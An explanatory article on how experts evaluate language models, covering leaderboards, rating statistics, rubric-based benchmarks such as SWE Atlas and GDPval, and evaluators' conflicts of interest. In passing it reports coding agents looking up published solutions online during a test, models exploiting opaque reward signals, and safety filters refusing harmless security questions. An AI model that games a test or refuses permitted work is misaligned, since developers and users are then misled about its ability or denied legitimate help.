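# Expert human evaluation of large language models and conflicts of interest in commercial evaluators

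## What is expert human evaluation of a language model, and who carries it out?

In expert human evaluation, people who know a subject read and score the answers of a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In a typical task, a programmer sees a coding request, such as repairing a function that crashes on empty input, and two unlabelled answers from different models. The programmer runs both pieces of code and marks yes or no for whether each one does what the request asked, is correct, runs efficiently and is readable to another person. The programmer then decides which answer is better and by how much, and gives a written reason. Scale AI's *Coding*, a public ranking that the company retired in March 2025, worked this way.

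The person who does this is called a rater. An expert rater is one the evaluator chose for their training or work experience in the subject. A leaderboard is a table, published by the evaluator, that ranks the models by their results.

### Why people still do the judging

Most testing of language models needs no human raters. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key or an automatic check, costs little to run, and anyone can repeat it. But many requests have no answer key. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Chatbot Arena*, their account of a website where visitors vote on which of two anonymous models answered better, that a definitive right answer is sometimes unattainable for complex tasks. No program can test whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good. AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write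 down what counts as good work in such fields, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about people who train AI to do their own jobs.

Even in software, where tests can check code automatically, code that passes may not satisfy an expert. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real faults from open-source Python projects, and a model's patch counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such a project, to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Unlike human contributors, the models had no chance to revise their patches after criticism, so METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on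 their ability.

In the same study, the maintainers also reviewed human patches that their projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68% of them. METR's estimate of one half already corrects for this by treating 68% as a perfect score. Still, this much disagreement with the projects' past decisions makes a single expert's verdict on a single answer weak evidence.

The other reason for returning to human evaluators is that models may have already seen the questions and answers in public tests. Developers train models on text from the internet, which includes well-known benchmarks, and a model that has seen the answers scores higher than its ability warrants. This is called contamination, and it can be unintentional. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* lists popular open training datasets that overlap with the benchmarks people then use to test the resulting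 models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three leading models, including one of OpenAI's own, could each reproduce the original human fix or word-for-word details of the problem for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its models had often failed and found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected code that worked.

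OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were also broken, and it called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for evaluation. Questions written by experts can also be flawed. Lambert cites a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The official answer is oganesson, which is probably a solid, probably reactive, and exists only when a laboratory makes a few atoms of it.

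### Ratings, comparisons and rubrics

A **standalone rating** scores one answer by itself, often as yes or no on a list of criteria. It can show that an answer is wrong and how, which matters to someone deciding whether to use a model at all. But raters have different standards, so one physician may rate an answer "adequate" that another would rate "poor". Standalone ratings also stop distinguishing between good models once those models pass nearly every item.

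A **pairwise comparison** is a judgment of which of two answers to the same request is better. Chiang and colleagues chose this method for Chatbot Arena because they could not expect a large crowd of strangers to apply one grading standard, and a comparison does not require one. Some evaluators use a **Likert scale**, a numbered scale of preference or quality; Scale's coding raters chose a number from 1 to 7. A model's **win rate** is the share of comparisons it wins, though studies differ in how they count ties. A win rate only shows how a model compares with others, so a model that wins 70% of its comparisons may still be unfit for the job. When both answers are bad, one still wins unless the form lets the rater object, as the "both are bad" button on Chatbot Arena does.

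A **rubric** is a written list of criteria, often with points, that a rater uses to check an answer. Rubrics are slow to write. The Chinese feature follows Katya, a former content marketer who joined several hundred other people on a project for Mercor, a company that sells such data. They wrote requests a user might make, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal, and one task took hours. Someone else can then apply the list, as can an **AI grader**, a language model used in place of a human rater. A rubric lets people see why an answer received its score. But raters can only use it to credit what its author thought of, so a good answer that takes an unexpected route may lose points, just as working code can fail an over-strict test.

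In a **blind evaluation**, the evaluator does not tell raters which model produced an answer, or whether a person wrote it. This keeps raters from favouring a model because its name is famous. Raters can still guess, however. METR acknowledges that its maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, and Chiang and colleagues filter out conversations in which the name of a model or its maker appears. The company running the test still knows which model is which, and it chooses the requests, the raters, the models to include and the statistics.

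A **private test set** is a set of questions that the evaluator keeps unpublished so that developers cannot train on them. The protection is imperfect because testing a commercial model requires sending it the questions, and the developer's logs may then contain them. For a commercial ranking, the bigger problem is that outsiders cannot read the questions to check whether they are fair, so they have to trust whoever holds them.

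### From comparisons to a score

A leaderboard has to turn thousands of comparisons among dozens of models into one column of numbers. Raw win rates will not do, since a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each model a single strength, and the difference between two strengths fixes how often one should beat the other. On the scale familiar from chess ratings, the formula is:

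P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A) / 400))

*GenAI Arena* (2024) uses the example of A at 1200 and B at 1100. The difference, 1100 − 1200, is −100, and dividing by 400 gives −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.56. Adding 1 gives 1.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so with a lead of 100 points A should win about 64% of comparisons. A lead of 400 points means about 91%, and a lead of 10 points about 51%. Adding 500 to every score would change no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

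In practice evaluators run the formula backwards. They have the wins and losses, and they look for the set of scores that would have made that record most probable. Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, do this by minimising the sum, over all pairs of models, of

−[w × log P(A beats B) + l × log P(B beats A)]

where w and l are A's wins and losses against B, and a tie adds half to each. Chatbot Arena began with the Elo system from chess, which updates a rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits players who improve. A language model mostly stays as it was on release, and the site had the whole history of votes to hand, so the order of the votes ought not to matter. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group then behind the site, gives this as the reason for moving to Bradley–Terry, along with steadier ratings and better estimates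 of their uncertainty. People still call the scores "Elo".

The meaning of any such number depends on the scale. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) converts Arena points using the constant e (about 2.718) instead of the 10 in the formula above, so a 100-point lead becomes an expected win rate of 56%.

A more serious problem is that a single score cannot show that a model is better at some tasks than others. Suppose half of all requests concern code and half concern prose. Three models write prose equally well, but in code A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400. A then beats B in about 70% of all comparisons (91% of those on code and half of those on prose), and B beats C equally often. Scores fitted to those two results predict that A will beat C 85% of the time, but A actually wins about 75%, because it wins 99% of the code comparisons and half of the prose ones. *Strategic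 Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) makes the general point that where ability varies by category, there may be no set of single scores that reproduces the models' average win rates. A lawyer who chooses a model from an overall ranking is therefore relying on results averaged over other people's requests.

### Who runs the evaluations

Human-data companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit people to write or rate data and sell the result to model developers. All three also publish tests of models. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), for example, is a benchmark and leaderboard built on 50 simulated tax assignments. User-vote sites let any visitor put a request to two unnamed models and pick the better answer. The one that researchers and developers cite most is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley.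 It later became a company called LMArena and took its current name in January 2026. Developers also test their own models with people. Lambert notes that they still use human comparisons for qualities that benchmarks miss, and for OpenAI's GDPval, professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results. Academic and non-profit groups, such as METR, run smaller studies, usually to answer one question rather than to maintain a ranking.

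These categories overlap. Scale now also runs a user-vote board, described in *SEAL Showdown Methodology*. Developers are partly customers too, because testing with people is burdensome and they would often rather pay someone else to do it. Summer Yue of Scale made this argument for outside evaluation in a 2024 conference talk, *Trustworthy human evaluations for Large Language Models*.

A human-data company may rank the models of the same developers who buy its data. Mercor, for example, sells training data and evaluation to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as 茄子 reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). Such a company could lose money if its ranking embarrassed a large customer. Arena also has reasons to stay on good terms with developers. It is a venture-funded company, and developers including OpenAI have used it to try out models before release, according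 to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. Each of these is a **conflict of interest**, meaning a financial or personal tie that gives an evaluator a reason to favour one result, whether or not it does so. Developers who test their own models have an even more obvious interest, which readers can take into account.

On 29 May 2024, Scale turned expert rating into a public, commercial ranking by launching its SEAL leaderboards, named for its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab. The first four covered coding, instruction following, mathematics and use of several languages. In its announcement, *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), the company promised neutrality, private test sets and experts vetted through interviews and tasks with known answers. It contrasted this vetting with community rankings, where nobody checks what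 the voters know. Because developers can log the questions put to their models, Scale said it would by default list a model only the first time its developer's systems were given the questions. Scale paid for the leaderboards itself and said it planned to bring in outside organisations to review the work. In the same announcement, it opened Scale Evaluation, a platform for developers to test and improve their models, to general use.

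SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024) described Scale as a supplier of training data to OpenAI and reported that OpenAI's models had come first, alone or jointly, in three of the four rankings. This is weak evidence that Scale favoured OpenAI, because a GPT-4 model had also topped the Chatbot Arena table that LMSYS published the previous December, which was based on ordinary users' votes. The margins were also thin. In coding, two OpenAI models and one Google model shared first place with 1155, 1144 and 1112 points. If Scale used the Elo scale from chess, the 43-point gap between the highest and lowest of these scores means that the higher-scoring model would win about 56% of comparisons between the two.

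## How do experts score answers to instructions and coding requests?

Scale published step-by-step descriptions of two of the leaderboards it launched in 2024. One covered instruction following, meaning whether a model does everything a detailed request asks for, and the other covered coding. Scale retired the first in January 2025 and the second in March 2025. On both, experts wrote the requests, read the answers and scored them. On the rankings that replaced them, experts write the tasks and marking criteria, and a language model does much of the marking.

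### Writing the requests

For the instruction-following set, over 40 people with backgrounds in fields such as linguistics, cognitive psychology and education drafted more than 2,500 requests, according to Scale AI's *Instruction Following*. Scale barred them from using public sources or language models, to guard against contamination. Two experts reviewed each draft, and Scale dropped requests that were vague or that a simple web search could answer, leaving about 1,500. Internal auditors then examined a random 10% sample. In a final review, Scale removed any request that scored below 4–5 on a Likert scale, which left 1,054.

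The nine categories are all kinds of everyday writing. Scale counts 385 requests for general text such as messages, recipes, jokes and essays; 232 for poems, stories, social media posts and similar content; 89 that ask the model to play a persona; and 290 for lists of ideas with a set length or format. These total 996, and Scale does not account for the other 58. A good score on this leaderboard was therefore evidence that a model handled casual requests well, but it had little bearing on whether the model could follow a company's refund policy.

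Programmers and data scientists, whom Scale AI had screened for experience, wrote the coding set under a similar ban on copying from public sites such as GitHub. The set shrank from 2,500 requests to 1,500 and then to 1,000, and its reviewers also ran the code. The requests cover ten uses. Writing new code (207), fixing faults (153) and explaining existing code (144) make up half the set, while 52 requests concern translation into another programming language and 48 concern tests. Scale AI offered results by use and by language as well as overall, but a ranking of 28 models on 48 requests would be based on very little data.

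### One task from start to finish

Suppose one of the 153 requests to fix code is about a function that averages a list of prices and crashes when the list is empty. The user wants the function to return a blank value in that case and wants nothing else changed. Scale picks two models at random, sends both the request, and gives their answers to a rater, who runs the code in Scale's software.

Answer 1 returns zero for an empty list. The code no longer crashes, but an average price of zero is false, and the user asked for a blank. Answer 2 returns the blank but also renames two variables. The rater marks each answer "yes" or "no" for following the request, correctness, efficiency and readability. Answer 1 gets a "no" on each of the first two, and the rater has to write a reason for each "no". Answer 2 gets a "yes" on all four. The rater then compares the answers on a scale from 1 (answer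 1 is much better) to 7 (answer 2 is much better), chooses 6 and explains why.

Two other raters do the same task separately. One of them takes "nothing else changed" literally, marks answer 2 down for the renamed variables, and chooses 5. Two layers of reviewers then go over the ratings, and internal auditors check a random 10% of the finished tasks.

Scale does not explain how its reviewers treat the difference between a 6 and a 5, or how it combines three such ratings into one result. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, an outside account of the launch, reports that Scale ranked the models with a variation on Elo. Such a system needs a win, a loss or a tie from each comparison, and a 5 could count as a full win, a partial win or something close to a tie. Two companies with identical ratings could therefore publish different scores if they counted a 5 differently.

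Raters could also leave the correctness of code unmarked if the code worked only inside a large program they did not have, or if it depended on an outside file or service. Much professional software is like this, but the board mostly tested code that fit in a chat window.

### The unexplained percentage

Instruction following was scored in the same way, with three raters per task, the same two review layers and the same audit. The main difference was the number of standalone ratings. Raters marked each of the two answers yes or no on 12 criteria, making 24 marks in all, before choosing a preference from 1 to 7. Scale does not list the 12 criteria, but *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* mentions two of them, how well the answer reflects the request and how useful it is.

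Each pair of models was compared at least 50 times, each time on a randomly chosen request. With only 50 comparisons between two equally good models, chance alone can easily put one model's share of wins anywhere between 36% and 64%. But the final table has 19 models, so each took part in at least 900 comparisons, which reduces the same uncertainty to about three points either way. The leaderboard was therefore much more reliable for a model's overall standing than for which of two closely ranked models was better.

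The final table gives each of the 19 models a percentage, from 91.96 for OpenAI's o1 and 87.75 for second-placed DeepSeek R1 down to 79.37. Scale does not explain how it calculated these figures from the ratings. They cannot be the models' win rates against one another, because each win is another model's loss and the average would be 50%. They probably come from the standalone ratings, which could produce R1's figure in at least two ways. Raters may have answered "yes" to 87.75% of all the criteria they checked, or 87.75% of R1's answers may have met all 12 criteria. In the second case, if failures on different criteria were independent, R1 would have met each criterion about 98.9% of the time, since 0.989¹² is roughly 0.88. R1 would therefore ignore part of a request about one time in eight under the first reading and about one time in ninety under the second.

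### Rank (Upper Bound)

The coding table gives each model a score with a 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated so that, if Scale repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the model's true score. Scale used the intervals to set the order, through a rule it calls Rank (Upper Bound):

rank of a model = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

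OpenAI's o1 scored 1083 ± 30, an interval of 1053 to 1113. Eight models have higher raw scores, and four of them illustrate the rule.

| Model | Score | Lower limit | Upper limit | Lower limit above 1113? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 1237 ± 31 | 1206 | 1268 | Yes |
| o3-mini | 1137 ± 34 | 1103 | 1171 | No |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 1132 ± 31 | 1101 | 1163 | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1100 ± 31 | 1069 | 1131 | No |
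| o1 (December 2024) | 1083 ± 30 | 1053 | 1113 | |

Only the leader's lower limit is above 1113, so only the leader is clearly better than o1. That gives o1 rank 2, although it is ninth by raw score. The seven models between the leader and o1 also have rank 2.

When two intervals do not overlap, as with the leader and o1, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance in which requests and pairings came up. But overlap does not mean that the models are equally good. The intervals for o3-mini and o1 overlap, and the gap between their scores is 54 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error for the gap is the square root of 34² + 30², or about 45, rather than 34 + 30. Since 54 is more than 45, o3-mini would count as better than o1 in an ordinary statistical test, although they have the same rank under the rule.

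One reason to be this strict is that a table of 28 models contains 378 pairs, and even if all the models were equally good, a test that is wrong 5% of the time would find a "difference" in about 19 of them. But a model can also rank higher because its score is uncertain, as can happen with a new model that has few comparisons. If Scale had collected four times as many comparisons for o1 alone, o1's margin would have halved to about 15. With the same score of 1083, its upper limit would then be 1098, the lower limits of o3-mini and GPT-4o would both be above that, and o1 would fall from rank 2 to rank 4.

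Intervals of this kind don't account for errors that all the ratings share. If Scale's raters tended to prefer answers with long explanations, more ratings would narrow the interval without correcting the bias in the score.

Scale still uses the rule. In June 2026, six models shared first place on its leaderboard for restructuring code, with scores from 42.38% to 54.76%.

### Why experts now write criteria instead of rating answers

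Scale gives no reason for retiring the two boards, but one may be the amount of human work they required. The instruction-following board compared 19 models, which make 171 pairs. With 50 comparisons per pair and three raters per comparison, it required at least 25,650 completed tasks, each with two answers to read and 24 criteria to mark. A twentieth model would have required another 2,850 tasks, and each later model would have needed a similar batch. A rubric is expensive to write, but the evaluator pays for it only once. After that, each new model costs only the computing time for its answers and the AI grader's verdicts.

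The difference in speed between AI and expert grading is visible on Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page. In late November 2026, the page listed AI-graded boards and two boards, for writing and everyday questions, on which professionals still compare answers. The AI-graded board for instruction following already ranked OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, while the newest OpenAI and Google models on the two expert-judged boards were GPT 5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

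Answers have also become longer. On one of Scale's current coding boards, the best models typically write more than 1,200 words about how a program works, after running up to several hundred commands to investigate it. To verify two such answers, a rater would have to repeat much of the investigation for each. If an engineer investigates the question once and lists the facts that a correct answer must contain, the same list can be used to grade every later model.

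The companies are also open about a commercial reason for using rubrics, which is that developers can use them to train models as well as test them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned more points, so a checklist that an AI grader can apply can supply those points. Developers had long trained models on pairwise comparisons too, but He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, object that this takes vast numbers of comparisons and produces a reward that nobody can interpret and that models learn to exploit.

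The change means that experts make their judgments earlier. A rater at Scale saw the answer and could object to anything in it, whereas an expert writing a rubric has to describe possible mistakes in advance, precisely enough that automated scoring gives the same result the expert would have given.

### Rubrics for instructions

Automatic tests of instruction following came before expert scoring. The best known, IFEval, uses 25 kinds of instruction that a simple program can check, such as a word count or a forbidden character. When Scale built its own leaderboard, it criticised IFEval for being limited to such instructions and said models had become too well adapted to it. Surge AI objects that a model can pass by writing nonsense, as long as it avoids commas and the letter "c". In *AdvancedIF and Our Philosophy on Building Benchmarks*, Surge blames a general habit of measuring what is easy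 to verify at the expense of what is useful.

AdvancedIF was the first attempt by Surge and Meta to do better. Meta designed the benchmark, and Surge supplied the experts who wrote all 1,645 conversations and their rubrics. There are three kinds:

- 402 single requests, each with at least six instructions about matters such as tone, format and length.
- 736 longer conversations in which the model has to remember instructions from earlier turns.
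- 507 conversations that test obedience to a system prompt, the standing orders that a company gives a model before any user arrives.

The person who wrote a request also wrote its rubric, of up to 20 criteria, so that the criteria would match the request's purpose. Other people then reviewed the rubric several times. To mark the answers, He and colleagues chose an OpenAI model, o3-mini, partly because it was cheap. The model checks each criterion separately, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them.

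The experts kept a request only if the model they were working with failed it. This made the benchmark hard, but it also skewed it towards the weaknesses of that model and similar models. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 led with 77.9%, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 74.7%. Every model did worse on the two kinds of conversation than on single requests.

The published benchmark scores call for some caution because they come from an existing model asked to do the grading. When He and colleagues later used rubrics for training, they found that this method did not give the best results, so they trained a special grader. According to Surge AI, that grader agreed with human graders 41% better on the measure used.

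Half a year later, in June 2026, Surge AI wrote that leading models had largely mastered the simple, independent instructions that make up AdvancedIF. *ComplexIF* (2026) still builds on the experts' work. It started from 600 of the AdvancedIF requests, kept the human-written rubrics, and had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, turn the requests into longer conversations.

Surge's own successor is ComplexConstraints, a set of 75 requests with 1,559 criteria, in which the instructions depend on one another. In one request, a team of six has £3,000 to equip a new office. Nobody except the boss may spend more than £500, standing desks take priority, one employee has a medical need, and desk plants do not count towards anyone's individual budget. The model must draft an email to the boss with prices and totals, and the rubric has 30 items. Some requirements are unstated. For example, if a restaurant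 manager asks for a staff schedule and mentions that some employees keep religious dietary rules, the model should infer that those employees cannot prepare pork.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) describes how Surge's experts write such rubrics. One expert drafts the request and a reference answer, which form the basis for the rubric, and a second expert reviews the result. A senior reviewer settles disagreements. Before writing any criteria, the rubric writer reads several models' answers and restates in plain words what the user wants and why. A rubric based only on the literal request would give points for lists of beginner's vocabulary to a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish economics article.

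Mehta and colleagues found that strictly following the usual advice to test one thing per criterion makes scores less accurate, because a confidently wrong answer can earn partial credit. If the rubric for the office budget gave one point for stating a total and another for the right total, an answer with a wrong total would still earn half the points. Their rubric writers aim for the smallest criterion that is still meaningful.

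The author then tests every criterion on the AI grader by marking the reference answer by hand and checking that the grader gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the wording may be ambiguous, and the author revises it. Next, the author changes the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the grader's verdict flips too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader flagged the words "his heart" until the author specified that alliteration means repeating stressed consonants at the start of words. A human rater in Scale's old procedure would have known that without being told.

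As on AdvancedIF, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. In early June 2026, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 40.4% of the time, and two models never passed. Surge AI reports that by late November, Gemini 4 Hydrogen led with 73.7%. That is fast progress, but the all-or-nothing rule makes it look more sudden than it was. If each request had 20 criteria and failures were independent, a pass rate of 40.4% would correspond to meeting about 95.6% of individual criteria, and 73.7% would correspond to about 98.5%.

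The grader's mistakes multiply in the same way. If it wrongly fails one satisfied criterion in a hundred, about 18% of perfect answers to a 20-item rubric will fail (1 − 0.99²⁰). The sample is also small. With 75 requests, a score near 73% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, and the six leading models in late November scored between 70.1% and 73.7%. The differences between models are somewhat more reliable than that margin suggests because all models answer the same requests, but the order of those six could easily change with a different set of 75.

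Surge also wrote 1,000 requests with rubrics in the same way for training. Mehta and colleagues trained a small open model on them, and the share of criteria it met on unseen requests rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost level with a model about 60 times its size. Its score on AdvancedIF also rose by 8.4 points, so training on rubrics of this kind evidently improves performance on other tests. This training also makes a score on ComplexConstraints harder to interpret, because a model trained on Surge's companion set has already practised on similar material from the same authors.

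### Tests and rubrics for coding agents

On the old coding leaderboard, models responded to requests for a piece of code or an explanation. Developers now mostly want to know how well a model works as a coding agent, which reads files, runs programs and makes changes across a whole software project by itself. Scale currently tests this with SWE Atlas, a suite of 284 tasks that professional engineers wrote around 18 open-source projects (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026, *SWE Atlas*). Siegel (2026), in *SWE Atlas is Complete*, describes the suite's three parts as one working cycle: understanding a system before changing it, checking that it behaves as it should, and keeping its structure sound.

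| Board | Tasks | What counts as solved | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase QnA | 124 | The answer meets every criterion, and the agent has changed no code | Opus 5, 63.17% (December 2026) |
| Test Writing | 90 | The agent lists its tests accurately, the tests catch broken code, and they meet every required criterion | Fable 5.1, 67.04% (November 2026) |
| Refactoring | 70 | The project's tests still pass, and the change meets every required criterion | Fable 5, 54.76% (June 2026) |

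On the first board, an agent answers a question about how a program behaves. In one example on Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* page, a developer is measuring the speed of a website. The first request takes time to connect, but the measured connection time for later requests is exactly zero, and on one Windows machine all the timings are occasionally zero. The developer asks whether the measuring tool is broken. It is not, and the rubric lists the points a complete answer must explain, such as that later requests reuse the first connection and that the Windows readings come from the limited precision of that system's clock.

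An agent fails the task if its answer misses even one point in the rubric. Raghavendra and colleagues give the example of a question about why an email service sometimes forwards replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 set up a database, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent four test replies and showed that one went to the wrong person. But the rubric also required testing a reply that matched no contact, which GPT-5.4 didn't do. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code. Both answers count as failures, although a human rater comparing them would easily have preferred GPT-5.4's.

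For Test Writing, the agent writes tests for a part of the program that lacks them. A program can check whether the tests work by running them on the intact code, where they should pass, and again after removing the code they are supposed to test, when they should fail. The rubric covers whether the tests include all the important cases. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. In the example on Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* page for the Refactoring board, the agent has to move the code that deletes a customer's web domain into a separate function. The project's tests can show that deletion still works, but they would also pass if the agent wrote the new function and never used it. The rubric therefore also covers whether the old code calls the new function and whether four leftover lines are gone.

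This second check changes the results considerably. On tests alone, every model that Raghavendra and colleagues compared would have solved between 60% and 80% of the refactoring tasks. The share that met the required criteria was 15 to 40 points lower, and it separated strong models from weak ones far better. METR similarly found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. But METR asked people responsible for the code, while Scale has Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 apply criteria that engineers wrote in advance. Anthropic's models also lead all three boards, which matters if AI graders favor their own developer's models.

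To keep the criteria fair, Scale requires the engineer who writes a task to supply a solution that passes every check. Three other experts then examine the rubric, and Scale deletes any item that at least two of them consider invalid, ambiguous or too tied to one particular solution. These steps address overly demanding criteria but do less about a bias towards thoroughness. Longer answers pass more often on Codebase QnA, and a list of facts to mention gives an agent little reason to be brief.

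Publishing the tasks let agents look up the real projects' solutions online, a problem that SEAL's private requests had avoided. According to Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* page for Test Writing, agents including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 began doing this during the test, and Scale had to change the tasks to prevent it. Scale has also raised the step limit for newer models in its standard testing software from 250 to 500, so their scores are not strictly comparable with older ones. Scale counts refusals as failures, which lowered the scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when safety filters stopped them from answering some harmless questions about security.

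The margins of error on these boards are also too narrow. Each agent tries each task three times, and Raghavendra and colleagues calculate the interval as if the attempts were independent. But an agent that solves a task once will probably solve it again. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's own software, succeeded in 43.49% of its attempts. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have solved about 8% of the tasks on all three attempts (0.4349³), but it solved 29.2%. Opus 5's score on Codebase QnA, 63.17 ± 5.01, is consistent with treating all 372 attempts as independent. If only the 124 tasks were treated as independent, the margin would be about 8.5. Four models already share first place on that board by Rank (Upper Bound), and more would share it with the wider margins.

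## How do experts judge professional and creative work?

Evaluators can't test a care plan, a reply to a worried patient or a bedtime story by running it, as they can a coding agent's program, so they have to decide what "good" means before scoring. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, measures whether a professional would rank a model's work as high as a colleague's. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, awards points for what physicians wanted an answer to contain and deducts points for dangerous faults. In Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, from 2026, professional writers choose the better of two texts.

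| | GDPval | HealthBench | Hemingway-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer competes with | A professional's finished work | A list of criteria for that conversation | Another model's answer |
| Experts' part in the verdict | They read and rank each piece of work | They write the criteria, and an AI grader applies them | They read and compare each pair |
| If all models improved equally | Scores would rise | Scores would rise | Scores would barely move |

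### GDPval: as good as a colleague's

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations, from software developers to nurses, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. They took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP and, within those, selected the occupations with the highest total earnings among those done mainly on a computer. They recruited people with at least four years' experience in each occupation, and an average of 14. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten went on to write tasks.

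Each expert turned a piece of real work into a task. A task consists of a request, usually with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and the product the expert made in response. Each task went through at least three reviews, and five on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The scores come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI published. Half of these take a professional five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

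To grade a model, another professional from the same occupation reviews the request and files, ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and justifies the ranking in writing. Each comparison takes over an hour. OpenAI collected three attempts per task from each model and showed each attempt to three graders. This required 1,980 comparisons per model, about a year of full-time work for one person. The first round covered seven models.

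Claude Opus 4.1 did best in that round, with graders judging 47.6% of its work to be as good as the professional's or better. The figure depends on how often graders called ties, so a score near 50% does not by itself show that the model nearly matched the professionals. If a model's work were always equal in quality to the professional's, it would score 100% with graders who called every pair a tie and about 50% with graders who always picked a winner.

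### What the graders rewarded

Claude's work stood out for its appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5's stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not do everything requested, and Gemini and Grok frequently failed to supply promised files.

More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues added general instructions to render every page as an image and inspect it, the squares disappeared and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points, though the instructions contained no law or accounting. The graders were right to penalize the squares, since a client would also send back a report full of them, but a reader who takes the win rate as a measure of professional knowledge will be off by about five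 points.

A ranking also doesn't show how serious each loss was. Other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work and sorted it by severity. They rated about 3% as catastrophic, which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, and another 26% as unfit for use. They considered roughly half usable but weaker than the professional's work, and they preferred the model's version in the remaining 23%.

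What a win rate is worth to an employer depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a professional lets the model try once, reads the result, and does the job by hand if it isn't good enough. Then, on average:

time needed = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × time by hand

In this calculation, the published tasks take a professional an average of 404 minutes by hand, and checking the model's work takes 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the professional would redo the other 61% of tasks by hand. The average total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The model alone is 90 times as fast as the professional, but a professional using it is only 1.12 times as fast as one working without it. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, the professional would have finished sooner without help. The break-even point is a win rate of about 27%, which is 109 divided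 by 404. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the calculation leaves out catastrophic mistakes, and in some jobs one of those could cancel out years of saved time.

### Why the graders could guess

OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content of the work. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who had seen a few dozen files could probably tell which one a machine had made. Editing out these traits would have improved the blinding, but the graders would then have judged edited work instead of the models' actual output.

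This leak matters more when comparing people with machines than when ranking models alone. A lawyer who recognises the machine's brief might mark it down out of professional pride, or forgive faults that would look careless in a colleague's. The results don't show which happened more often. The models also worked under different conditions. OpenAI took Claude's answers from Anthropic's app so that Claude could use its file-creation feature, and gave its own models web search and a tool for running code.

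GDPval's tasks are easier than the jobs in one respect, because each request contains everything the worker needs to know. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their length and left models to work out where the data was and what format to use, GPT-5 did worse. Win rates also fell steadily as tasks got longer. GDPval also leaves out work that requires talking to other people or using a firm's own software, which takes up much of the week in many of the 44 occupations.

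### Where GDPval stands now

Scores rose quickly. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals 70.9% of the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI GPT-5.2 launch aims to silence concerns it is falling behind Google* (2025). Patwardhan and colleagues had planned for models that become too strong for this comparison, so a strong model's work can replace the professional's as the baseline. The test could then continue indefinitely, but its score would no longer measure how models compare with people.

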